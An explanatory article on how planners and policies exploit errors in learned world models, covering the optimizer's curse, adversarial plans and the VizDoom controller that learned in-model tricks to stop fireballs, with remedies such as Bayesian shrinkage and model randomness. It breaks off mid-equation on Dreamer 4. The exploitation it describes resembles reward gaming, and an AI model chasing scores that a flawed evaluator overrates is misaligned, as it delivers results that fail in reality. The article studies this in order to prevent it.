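# How planners exploit errors in learned world models

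## How an agent plans with a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from reward, a number that scores the outcome of each action. In the model-based form, the agent first learns to predict what its actions will do, then uses those predictions to choose the actions that it expects to earn the most reward. Researchers call the learned predictor a world model, or a dynamics model. Its main appeal is that the agent needs less real experience. Model-free algorithms, by contrast, learn to act directly from real trials, without a predictor. On a simulated running robot, the model-based method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) needed 8 times less data than one leading model-free algorithm and 125 times less than another. However, every learned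 model has errors, and a search for high predicted reward tends to find them.

### The decision problem

A robot arm might have to move a cube to a marked spot on a table. Time is divided into short steps. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position and motion of the cube. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, here a set of motor commands. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, which might be minus the distance between the cube and the marked spot.

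The standard formal model of this setting is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that $T$ assumes the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The state should therefore include speeds, because a sliding cube's position alone does not determine where it will be a moment later.

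The agent's aim is to collect a large return, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away has less than 1 percent. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter, which is 100 steps in this case. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Solving the problem means finding a policy with the highest possible expected return.

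### Fitting a world model and rolling it forward

The agent does not know $T$. It does have a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action it took there and the state that followed, and learning a world model from them is ordinary supervised learning. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, gathered their first data by having simulated robots take random actions. They then trained a neural network $\hat f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, to minimize the average one-step error over the data set $D$:

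$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| (s_{t+1} - s_t) - \hat f_\theta(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2$$

The network predicts the change in the state because successive states are so similar that a network predicting the next state could look accurate by copying its input. Nagabandi and colleagues also rescaled the data so that positions and velocities carried equal weight in the error. They wrote the reward function by hand, but an agent can learn that too. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) describes this as usually the easier part, since it adds only one number to the prediction.

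When the environment is random, a network trained with squared error to output a single next state learns the average of the possible next states, as Moerland and colleagues point out. If the cube is balanced on an edge and falls left half the time and right half the time, the network will predict that it stays on its edge. Chua and colleagues had their networks output a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents noise, but a single bell curve still cannot represent a fall that goes either left or right. The variance also doesn't show where the network lacks training data, because far from that data it can take any value. Uncertainty from a lack of data is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. A common way to estimate it is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data and have the agent compare their predictions.

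A one-step prediction rarely settles what to do, because moving the cube takes many steps. So the agent applies the model repeatedly. It starts from the real current state, predicts the next one, feeds that prediction back in together with the next action, and continues:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \hat s_t + \hat f_\theta(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_t = s_t \text{ at the start.}$$

The resulting sequence is a rollout. At the twentieth step, the model's input is its own nineteenth prediction, a kind of input that one-step training did not include. Moerland and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate until the rollout diverges from the true dynamics, and conclude that one-step error is probably a poor measure of a model meant for long plans. Nagabandi and colleagues computed the error of multi-step rollouts against held-out real trajectories, but they used it to analyse their results and kept the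 one-step loss for training.

### Measured states, video frames and latent features

A simulator can provide the cube's exact position, but a real arm may have only a camera. In that case, there are two broad choices for what the model should predict.

A model that predicts the next video frame works as a learned simulator, producing images in response to actions. A person can watch the predicted video and judge whether it looks right. But the model has to generate the whole picture at every step of every imagined sequence, including details such as the grain of a table.

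Alternatively, the model can predict in a compressed space. An encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The planner can then score a plan without producing any images. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built their agent PlaNet this way because it had to evaluate thousands of action sequences at every time step. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so PlaNet's latent state carries information forward from earlier frames.

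*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a current example close to the running one. It trained an encoder and a predictor together from raw pixels and tested them on several tasks, including one in which a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to a target position. The training loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the actual next frame. With this term alone, the model could reach zero loss by encoding every image as the same point and always predicting that point, which would make it useless. The second term prevents this by pushing the latent states towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution.

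Their training data contain no rewards. The user specifies the task with a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner minimizes the squared distance between the encoding $z_g$ of that picture and the last latent state $\hat z_H$ of an $H$-step rollout:

$$\| \hat z_H - z_g \|^2$$

The negative of this distance serves as the return. A new picture can therefore define a new task without any retraining, but a plan's score depends on the encoder as well as the predictor. If the encoder places two visibly different arrangements of the cube close together, plans that end in them will get nearly the same score.

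### Searching for a sequence of actions

With a world model in hand, the agent can score any sequence of actions without moving the arm. It rolls the model forward through the sequence and adds up the discounted rewards. The total is the predicted return of the sequence, while its true return is what the arm would collect by carrying the sequence out. A planner in this setting looks for

$$\arg\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \, r(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

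where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. The only difference from the problem the agent really wants to solve is the hat on $s$: predicted states stand in for true ones.

The simplest method is random shooting, which draws many action sequences at random, scores each and keeps the best. Nagabandi and colleagues used it. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) also uses it, because the planner has no learned parts of its own, so performance depends on the accuracy of the model. But random draws cover the possibilities more thinly as plans get longer. For an arm with seven motors, a twelve-step plan contains 84 numbers.

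The cross-entropy method concentrates its samples around action sequences that score well. In PlaNet, the planner starts with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 over each number in the action sequence. It samples a batch of sequences, scores each by its predicted return, and refits the mean and variance of each Gaussian to the best few. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds and then outputs the mean.

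A toy case shows how quickly this search converges. Suppose the plan is a single push along a line, and the world model predicts that a force of 2 units will bring the cube to rest on its spot. The first batch, drawn around 0, consists mostly of forces between −2 and 2. If the planner keeps the best tenth, the survivors lie between roughly 1.3 and 2.7, with a mean of about 1.7 and a standard deviation of about a third. The next batch, drawn from that narrower distribution, yields survivors within a few hundredths of 2. Now suppose the real table has more friction than the model has learned, so the cube needs a force of 3. The calculation is unchanged, so the planner still returns 2 with the same narrow spread, which reflects only that the model scores that value best. The 2026 paper *Supervise What Decides Success* likewise notes that when planners score plans by latent distance, the predicted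 distance alone determines how the candidates rank.

Unlike sampling, gradient-based planning uses the neural network's derivatives. The planner computes how a small change to each action would change the predicted return, shifts all the actions in the direction that improves it, and repeats. Moerland and colleagues note that these derivatives aren't available from the real world, so the learned model makes this method possible. It works best when transitions and rewards vary smoothly, and less well with discrete choices or infrequent rewards. In the cube task, for example, if the reward depends only on the cube's position, small changes to the arm's movement don't affect the reward until the gripper touches the cube, so the gradient is zero before contact.

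Whatever the search method, the agent rarely carries out the whole plan. It executes the first action, observes the actual result, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control, or receding-horizon control. If the cube slides a little further than predicted, the next plan starts from where the cube actually is. Nagabandi and colleagues describe the method as known to compensate well for errors in the model. Maes and colleagues execute several actions before they replan. PlaNet replans at every step and resets its Gaussian each time to avoid getting stuck near its previous solution. The robot planner in *DexLatentWorld* (2026) starts its Gaussian from actions inferred from the training data, so the search begins near actions like those in the data. Replanning corrects the starting point of each plan but doesn't change the model, so an error in how the model predicts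 friction will affect the next plan too.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Running a new search at every step takes a lot of computation. The agent can instead train a policy inside the world model by running the policy there, scoring the resulting rollouts, and adjusting the policy to raise the predicted return. After training, the policy maps states directly to actions, so the agent no longer needs the model.

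Training a policy on data generated by a learned model goes back to Dyna, an algorithm Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, summarizes Dyna as a cycle of learning the model, generating data with it and improving the policy on those data. Dyna started from states the agent had actually visited and predicted one step ahead from each. Later systems have trained policies on much longer rollouts, and some train the policy only on these rollouts and use real data only to fit the model.

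Moerland and colleagues reserve "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that learn a policy, or a similar solution that covers all states, and call searching over action sequences "planning over a learned model". Nagabandi and colleagues and Chua and colleagues use "model-based reinforcement learning" for both, which is more convenient for studying model errors. In both cases, a planner, here meaning any procedure that chooses behaviour by maximizing predicted return, uses the model's predictions to evaluate behaviour.

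### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the agent can collect more data from the environment. Nagabandi and colleagues first fit a model to data from random actions. They then repeatedly let the planner act with the model, add the resulting transitions to the data set, and refit. This is meant to reduce distribution shift, the difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the planner visits. For example, random actions rarely lift a cube, so the first model is trained on few examples of lifted cubes. When the planner tries to lift one, it adds the missing examples, including some in which the cube falls.

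Offline learning removes that possibility. The agent receives a fixed data set, which another policy or a person may have produced, and has to settle on its behaviour before it acts. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where offline learning may be the only acceptable option, because records of past patients exist but no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on new ones. The need is less pressing in robotics, where an owner would like each new skill to draw on everything the robot has already recorded.

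Levine and colleagues cite a result from imitation learning that gives some idea of how mistakes can accumulate when an agent cannot collect more data. A policy learns to copy an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in its training data. If it can never collect more data, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2 \epsilon$, because one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states where it continues to err. If it can visit the states its own actions lead to and learn the right actions there, the bound grows as $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1. These bounds for imitators do not carry over directly to planners, but planners are also exposed to unfamiliar states.

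An offline agent can improve on the recorded behaviour only by doing something different, so it has to leave its data to some extent. Levine and colleagues trace the resulting distribution shift partly to the new states that a new policy visits and partly, "more subtly", to maximizing the expected return. Maximization causes what researchers call model exploitation, in which the planner chooses a plan or policy whose predicted return is high because the world model is wrong about it. For example, the cube reaches its spot in the rollout but ends up somewhere else when the arm carries out the plan.

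## Why maximizing predicted reward selects the model's errors

A planner can choose an overrated plan even when its world model is right on average. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model's error favours it, and the planner's ranking doesn't distinguish the two cases. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed this problem in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives, such as different ways to develop an oil field, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The same argument applies to a planner that ranks plans by predicted return.

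### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares $n$ plans. Plan $i$ has true return $v_i$, and the world model predicts

$$\hat v_i = v_i + e_i$$

where the error $e_i$ averages zero. The average runs over all the models the agent might have ended up with if its training data had come out differently. If someone names a plan in advance, the model's prediction for it is neither too high nor too low on average.

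The planner, however, looks at the predictions first and picks the plan $i^*$ with the highest one. Let $b$ be the plan that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true return than $b$, and the right one because no plan has a higher predicted return than $i^*$. The last expression is the error of one fixed plan, so it averages zero. The error of the chosen plan must therefore average zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives this proof, which doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution. The average is exactly zero only if the planner would pick the truly best plan whatever the errors were.

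The proof establishes the direction of the bias but not its size, which can be calculated for plans with equal true returns and independent, normally distributed errors. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one prediction falls below $v$, then the highest of $n$ predictions falls below $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$. The mean of that distribution is the average predicted return of the chosen plan. It exceeds the true return by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three plans, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand. For example, if a hundred plans all have a true return of 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the chosen plan's predicted return averages $10 + 2.51 \times 2$, or about 15.

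The bias shrinks when the plans differ more in true return, because errors are then less likely to change which plan is chosen. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three plans with evenly spaced true returns. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the errors, the average overestimate for the chosen plan is 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation mistake). At a spacing of three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07.

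Errors mislead the planner less when all the plans share them. Suppose two plans are equally good, and the model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the planner picks an overrated plan 75 percent of the time, because it does so whenever at least one plan is overrated. If the errors always match, it picks an overrated plan only 50 percent of the time, and the bias disappears. A world model that overrates every way of moving the cube by the same amount predicts too much reward, but the planner still chooses the right one.

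### A search that prefers the worse plans

In the example with a hundred equal plans, the planner loses nothing by its choice, since every plan is worth 10. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with picking the best treatment from a randomized experiment, distinguishes the winner's overestimate, which is how far its estimate exceeds its true value, from its shortfall, which is how far its true value falls below that of the best available option. In the example, the overestimate is 5 and the shortfall is 0.

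A shortfall arises easily when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose 90 familiar plans, which resemble the training data, each have a true return of 10, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 10 unfamiliar plans each have a true return of only 4, but the errors have a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and normal with mean zero, the highest predicted return among the familiar plans averages $10 + 2.47 \times 0.5$, or about 11.2, where 2.47 is the expected maximum of 90 standard normal draws. Among the unfamiliar plans, the highest predicted return averages $4 + 1.54 \times 5$, or about 11.7, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of 10 draws.

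The planner picks an unfamiliar plan about 54 percent of the time, so its choice is worth 6.8 on average. Picking a plan blindfold would average 9.4. The model's errors still average zero for every single plan, and nine plans in ten are good ones that it predicts accurately. The result also depends on how many plans the planner examines. With the same nine-to-one mix:

| Plans compared | Chance that an unfamiliar plan wins | Winner's average predicted return | Winner's average true return |
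|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 54% | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 16.5 | 4.0 |

### The planner leaves the data behind

The example fixes the share of unfamiliar plans at one in ten. A real planner can change that share as it searches, because it moves towards states and actions the model scores highly. This takes it away from regions where the model is too pessimistic and into regions where it is too optimistic. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in policies trained inside neural network world models of simulated robots. The policies exploited regions where the model had too little data, which caused what the paper calls "catastrophic failures". The paper notes that roboticists in the 1990s already knew the problem as model bias. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*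 (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls it planner overfitting.

The standard test for ordinary overfitting is to measure the model's error on data held out from training. Those data come from the same distribution as the training data, so the test can miss errors in the states the planner reaches, which come from a different distribution. Kurutach and colleagues therefore consider regularization and cross-validation insufficient. They also tried stopping policy training when the predicted return from held-out starting states no longer improved. This helped only partly, because the predictions still came from the same model, with the same consistent errors.

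*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a small example in which a model tests well but leads the planner to a bad action. In terms of the cube, suppose the arm can push with a force between 0 and 1. The return rises steadily from 0 to 10 as the force goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at full force because the cube slides off the table. The agent has unlimited data from random pushes and fits the best straight line through the origin. That line predicts a return of 9.95 at full force, so the planner pushes at full force and receives 0. The model's typical (root-mean-square) error across random pushes is only about 0.6, and testing it on fresh random pushes would give the same figure.

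Unlike the errors in Smith and Winkler's setting, this error doesn't average to zero over repeated training, because every new data set produces the same line. A common correction for the optimizer's curse is to choose with one set of estimates and judge the choice with an independent second set. That correction fails here because it requires the second set to be unbiased, and two models trained on separate data can share a bias.

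A more flexible model does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bastani and colleagues give an example where the correct model is available to the learner. They imagine an agency that has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. Some personal trait affects employment equally in both cities, but there is too little data from A to tell whether it matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. Its predictions are accurate for B but too high for A when people have low values of the trait. An optimizer sends those people to A for a gain that does not exist, and retraining on new data reproduces the mistake.

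They also ran a larger simulation with 43 locations, built so that no assignment of refugees could raise the expected employment rate. The predictive models were accurate and stable, and were trained on data from random assignments. Even so, the gains estimated with those models were around 60 percent. The simulation involves only one-off decisions, so it leaves out the further error that rollouts introduce for planners.

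### Favourable errors add up over a rollout

A plan's predicted return is the sum of its predicted rewards over many steps. Suppose the model's error in each step's reward has size 0.1 and a random sign. Over 25 steps, many of the errors cancel, and their total is typically about 0.5 in size. If a planner can find actions for which the error is positive at every step, the total error is 2.5. A test of one-step predictions would measure the same error size of 0.1 in both cases.

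The predicted states also drift away from the real ones. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) note in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that contact commonly triggers this drift, and that real and predicted trajectories can separate quickly after the robot touches something, even when the one-step error is small. If the model places the gripper a few millimetres too far left, the real gripper may miss a cube that the predicted one pushes. Every reward predicted after that point is for a situation that never occurs. How large the gap can become depends on the one-step error and the length of the plan.

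### Plans as adversarial examples

If errors are independent and the planner samples plans without using earlier scores, going from a hundred candidates to a thousand raises the winning plan's average error by less than one standard deviation. This calculation doesn't apply to the cross-entropy method or gradient-based planning, which use the scores of earlier candidates to construct better-scoring ones. If the model's error rises in some direction, the search can move in that direction.

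To attack an image classifier, an attacker keeps the classifier fixed and changes the pixels until it outputs the label the attacker wants. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) does this with a mosaic of coloured blocks, which a classifier eventually labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. In the paper's analogy with planning, the actions correspond to the pixels, the goal to the desired label, and the predicted return to the classifier's score. The paper calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. Unlike a deliberate attack, this doesn't require anyone to intend the failure, because a planner can produce such a plan simply by searching for a high score.

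The comparison also explains why an adversarial plan can look convincing, because the planner has optimized the predicted ending to resemble success. In two of the tasks that Tian and colleagues studied, at least 95 percent of adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real video frame is. A person who watched the predicted outcome would see a plausible picture of the cube in the right place. A check on whether the predicted states look familiar therefore misses most of these plans, even though the real states after execution may be far from the prediction.

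In neural networks with many inputs, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes this weakness in learned dynamics and blocks the gradient through the model's state input, so that the planner can't improve its score by slightly changing the states. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses a defence from image classification. During training, it looks for the small changes to states and actions that most increase the prediction error, and trains the model on those.

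Planners that use gradients may not exploit model errors more than other planners do. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured the gap between predicted and received return for several planners. All of them overestimated their return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a thirty-step horizon. A planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. However, much of the overestimate may have come from an estimate of later rewards that the planners added to their predictions, which was deliberately trained to be high. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large difference between search methods, but weaker evidence of how much exploitation they have in common.

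### Why a stronger search can give a worse plan

More search always finds a predicted return at least as high, provided the planner keeps the best plan so far. Whether the true return rises too depends on the errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language-model systems that propose changes and keep the best-scoring one, gives a formula that separates the two. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the predictions across candidates, $\kappa_n$ the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, and $h^2$ the share of the variance in predictions that reflects true differences. Leaving aside any error common to all candidates, the winner's advantage over the average candidate splits into

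$$\underbrace{h^2 \sigma \kappa_n}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-h^2)\, \sigma \kappa_n}_{\text{error}}$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and $h^2 = 0.5$, the top-predicted of a hundred candidates is predicted to beat the average by 5.0 but actually beats it by 2.5. With a thousand candidates, these figures rise to 6.5 and 3.2. The gap between predicted and true return grows, but the true return also improves, so a stronger search is still worthwhile if the errors are equally large for all plans.

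The nine-to-one mix of familiar and unfamiliar plans violates that condition because its worst plans have the largest errors. A larger sample makes it more likely that one of these plans will have an error large enough to get it selected. In the table above, going from ten plans to a thousand raises the selected plan's predicted return from 10.9 to 16.5 and lowers its true return from 9.5 to 4.0.

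Model errors also matter more as a search refines its candidates. At the start, some plans move the cube towards its spot and others knock it away, so the predicted differences are mostly real. After many rounds, all the surviving plans are predicted to reach the spot, and the remaining differences are small enough for errors to dominate. Tian and colleagues measured this by executing 50 candidates from the same round of a cross-entropy search on a navigation task. On average, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44 percent did at round 20.

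At 44 percent, the plan with the better prediction still tends to be the better plan, so this decline alone would slow the search without reversing it. The true return falls only if the search also moves into a region where the model's errors are larger or more favourable. Tian and colleagues found that later plans failed on problems that earlier plans in the same search had solved, and they identified such a region on the navigation task. Faulty position labels had caused the model to underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent, although its validation loss looked normal. The failing plans used actions that were too large.

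### The Bayesian correction and what it needs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes what true returns are like before the model has scored anything. Suppose the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the model's error on plan $i$ is normal with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The corrected estimate is

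$$\tilde v_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(\hat v_i - m)$$

The fraction is close to 1 for an accurate prediction, so the estimate stays near the predicted value, and close to 0 for an uncertain one, so the estimate shrinks most of the way to the mean.

Choosing the plan with the highest $\tilde v_i$ removes the expected disappointment. By definition, $\tilde v_i$ is the average true return of plan $i$ given all the predictions. The choice depends only on those predictions, so it adds no information about the plan, and the chosen plan's average true return still equals its $\tilde v_i$. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also gives a short argument that these choices are, on average, at least as good as choices based on the raw predictions.

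The true returns of the hundred plans in the nine-to-one mix have a mean of 9.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so a normal prior with those values is a reasonable approximation. This prior shrinks a familiar plan's predicted return only slightly, from 11.2 to 11.1, but shrinks an unfamiliar plan's from 11.7 to 9.7, so the familiar plan ranks higher. An unfamiliar plan would need a predicted return of about 24 to outrank it, four standard deviations above its true value.

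The correction changes the choice only because the planner has information about which predictions are unreliable and shrinks those more. If it assumed the same error variance for all plans, it would shrink every prediction by the same fraction and leave the ranking unchanged. It would predict a lower reward for the unfamiliar plan but still pick it.

So the method needs a prior that matches the real distribution of returns and an error variance for each plan. The prediction errors must also average zero or have a known bias that can be subtracted, and the straight-line model of the cube meets neither condition. Ben-Haim's notes include the question "where do you get these pdf's?" about these distributions. According to the 2019 post, the guarantee fails if the assumed prior is wrong, and people usually assume one that is too wide, which leaves part of the bias in place. Smith and Winkler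 suggest estimating the prior mean partly from the average of the predictions. That is harder for a planner, because the later rounds of a search contain only plans that have already scored well, so their average is inflated too.

When the world model is a neural network, the error variance is the hardest part to estimate. Chua and colleagues' networks output a variance, but it is unreliable far from the training data, where it is most needed. Ibarz and colleagues call accurate uncertainty estimates from neural networks "particularly challenging", though they cite some success on physical robots. If the agent estimates the standard deviation of its errors on the unfamiliar plans as 0.5 when it is really 5, it will shrink the prediction of 11.7 only to 11.5 and again choose the plan worth 4. The planner will also tend to find such cases, because a search for the highest corrected estimate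 favours plans whose uncertainty the model understates.

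## Policies trained inside a learned model

A policy trained inside a world model may be updated thousands of times before anyone tries it outside the model. Each update is another chance to favour behaviour that works only in the model.

Roboticists ran into this problem with hand-written simulators. In the 1990s some of them used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers, repeatedly scoring controllers in simulation, keeping the best and making altered copies to score next. If the simulated wheels grip the floor better than the real ones do, this process favours controllers that rely on the extra grip. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey discussed the problem in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites as an early account of behaviour that does well in simulation and poorly in reality. An engineer can look up the line of code that sets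 the friction in a hand-written simulator, but a learned model has no such line, and its errors depend on which situations the training data covered.

### How the term arose

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, no single work coined the term "model exploitation". Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the older terms "model bias" and "compounding error" from control theory, and both were in use by the early 2010s. Jeff Schneider wrote of "exploiting" an uncertain model as early as 1996, but the phrase "model exploitation" became common only after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019.

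Some authors now use the term "model exploitation" very broadly. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) applies it to a case in which a robotaxi drove on with a pedestrian trapped beneath it, because the car had failed to model the person there. Nothing in the paper's account suggests that a search for reward led the car to this error, and without such a search the case is an ordinary prediction failure with terrible consequences.

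### Learning to dodge fireballs in a model of the game

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from VizDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom adapted for research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which has to avoid them. The agent's return is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent survives an average of more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive attempts.

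Their agent has three components:

- V, for vision, compresses each video frame into a list of 64 numbers, $z_t$.
- M, for memory, is a recurrent neural network. It carries a hidden state $h_t$, a running summary of what has happened so far. From $z_t$, $h_t$ and the action $a_t$, it predicts a probability distribution for the next $z$ and the chance that the agent dies.
- C, the controller, is the policy. It computes the action from the other two components' outputs with a single matrix of weights, $a_t = W_c\,[z_t \; h_t]$.

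C has only 1,088 weights, while V and M together have about 6.1 million. Ha and Schmidhuber kept C small so that they could train it with an evolution strategy, which searches over the weights much as the cross-entropy method searches over action sequences.

They recorded 10,000 rollouts of the real game in which the agent acted at random. They trained V on the frames, then M on the compressed frames and the recorded actions. M then replaced the game, taking each action and producing the next $z$ until it predicted the agent's death. They trained C entirely inside M and scored it by how long the agent survived there.

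In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs in some rollouts. Sometimes it moved in a way that put out a fireball as it began to form. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber called this an adversarial policy and attributed such policies mainly to distribution shift.

They also pointed out that their specific design gives C access to $h_t$, from which M generates the imitation game. The controller can therefore read the game engine's internal memory, where a human player would see only the screen, and look for actions that push this memory into a favourable state. C still receives $h_t$ when it plays the real game, but there M only follows along and the monsters do not depend on it, so a trick that works by steering $h_t$ has no effect on them.

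### What randomness in the model did

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. M describes the next frame as a mixture of bell curves, each with its own weight, so one curve can represent "a monster fires" and another "no monster fires". A number called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how randomly M samples from this mixture. In the standard version of the technique, the program raises each weight to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

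If firing has a weight of 0.1 and not firing has a weight of 0.9, the monster fires 10 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the chance falls to about 3 in ten billion. It rises to 13 percent at 1.15 and 16 percent at 1.30. A higher temperature also widens each curve, so the fireballs follow less regular paths.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 rollouts of the real game. The ± figures show the spread between rollouts.

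| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survives almost to the limit in the model but does no better than random play in the game. (Its average is 17 steps below the random policy's, a small difference compared with the spread of either.) The monsters in the model never fire at this temperature, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller would therefore get a near-perfect score, so the score can't guide training toward better dodging. Extinguishing the fireballs, by contrast, required a particular pattern of movement that the controller had to discover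 during training.

Raising the temperature reduced both problems. It brought the fireballs back, so the controller benefited from dodging them. Ha and Schmidhuber report that it also made adversarial policies harder to find, probably because these policies depend on steering M through an exact sequence of hidden states, which random draws keep disrupting. Dodging depends less on an exact sequence, so it still works. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, because the model had become harder than the game.

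Setting the randomness too high, at 1.30, reduced the real score by almost a third, to 753. In a very noisy model the agent sometimes dies for reasons it could not have acted on, so skilful play earns little more than clumsy play. The controller's scores were more consistent, however, with a spread of 139 steps compared with 556 for the best controller, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky.

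The temperature is hard to choose without the real game. Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so anyone relying on them would pick 0.10, the setting in the table that does worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only because they tested every controller in the real game, which an offline agent can't do. Dodging fireballs was simple enough to need only one round of real play and training. For harder tasks, they proposed online learning, which repeats those rounds.

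### What holds Dreamer 4 to realistic behaviour

Seven years later, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trained a policy in the same general way for a much longer task, without playing the real game during training. The agent, Dreamer 4, plays Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. Its goal is to find a diamond, which requires first making a series of tools. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The only training data were 2,541 hours of recordings of people paid to play.

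Training has three phases. The agent first learns a video world model from the recordings. Next it learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards. Finally it improves the imitating policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts that the world model generates. In this last phase the policy minimizes

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

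$D^+$ contains the imagined states from which the return was at least as high as the agent had estimated, and $D^-$ contains the rest. $N$ is the total number of states in the two sets. The first two terms make the actions taken in $D^-$ states less likely and those taken in $D^+$ states more likely, with equal weight because $\alpha = 0.5$.

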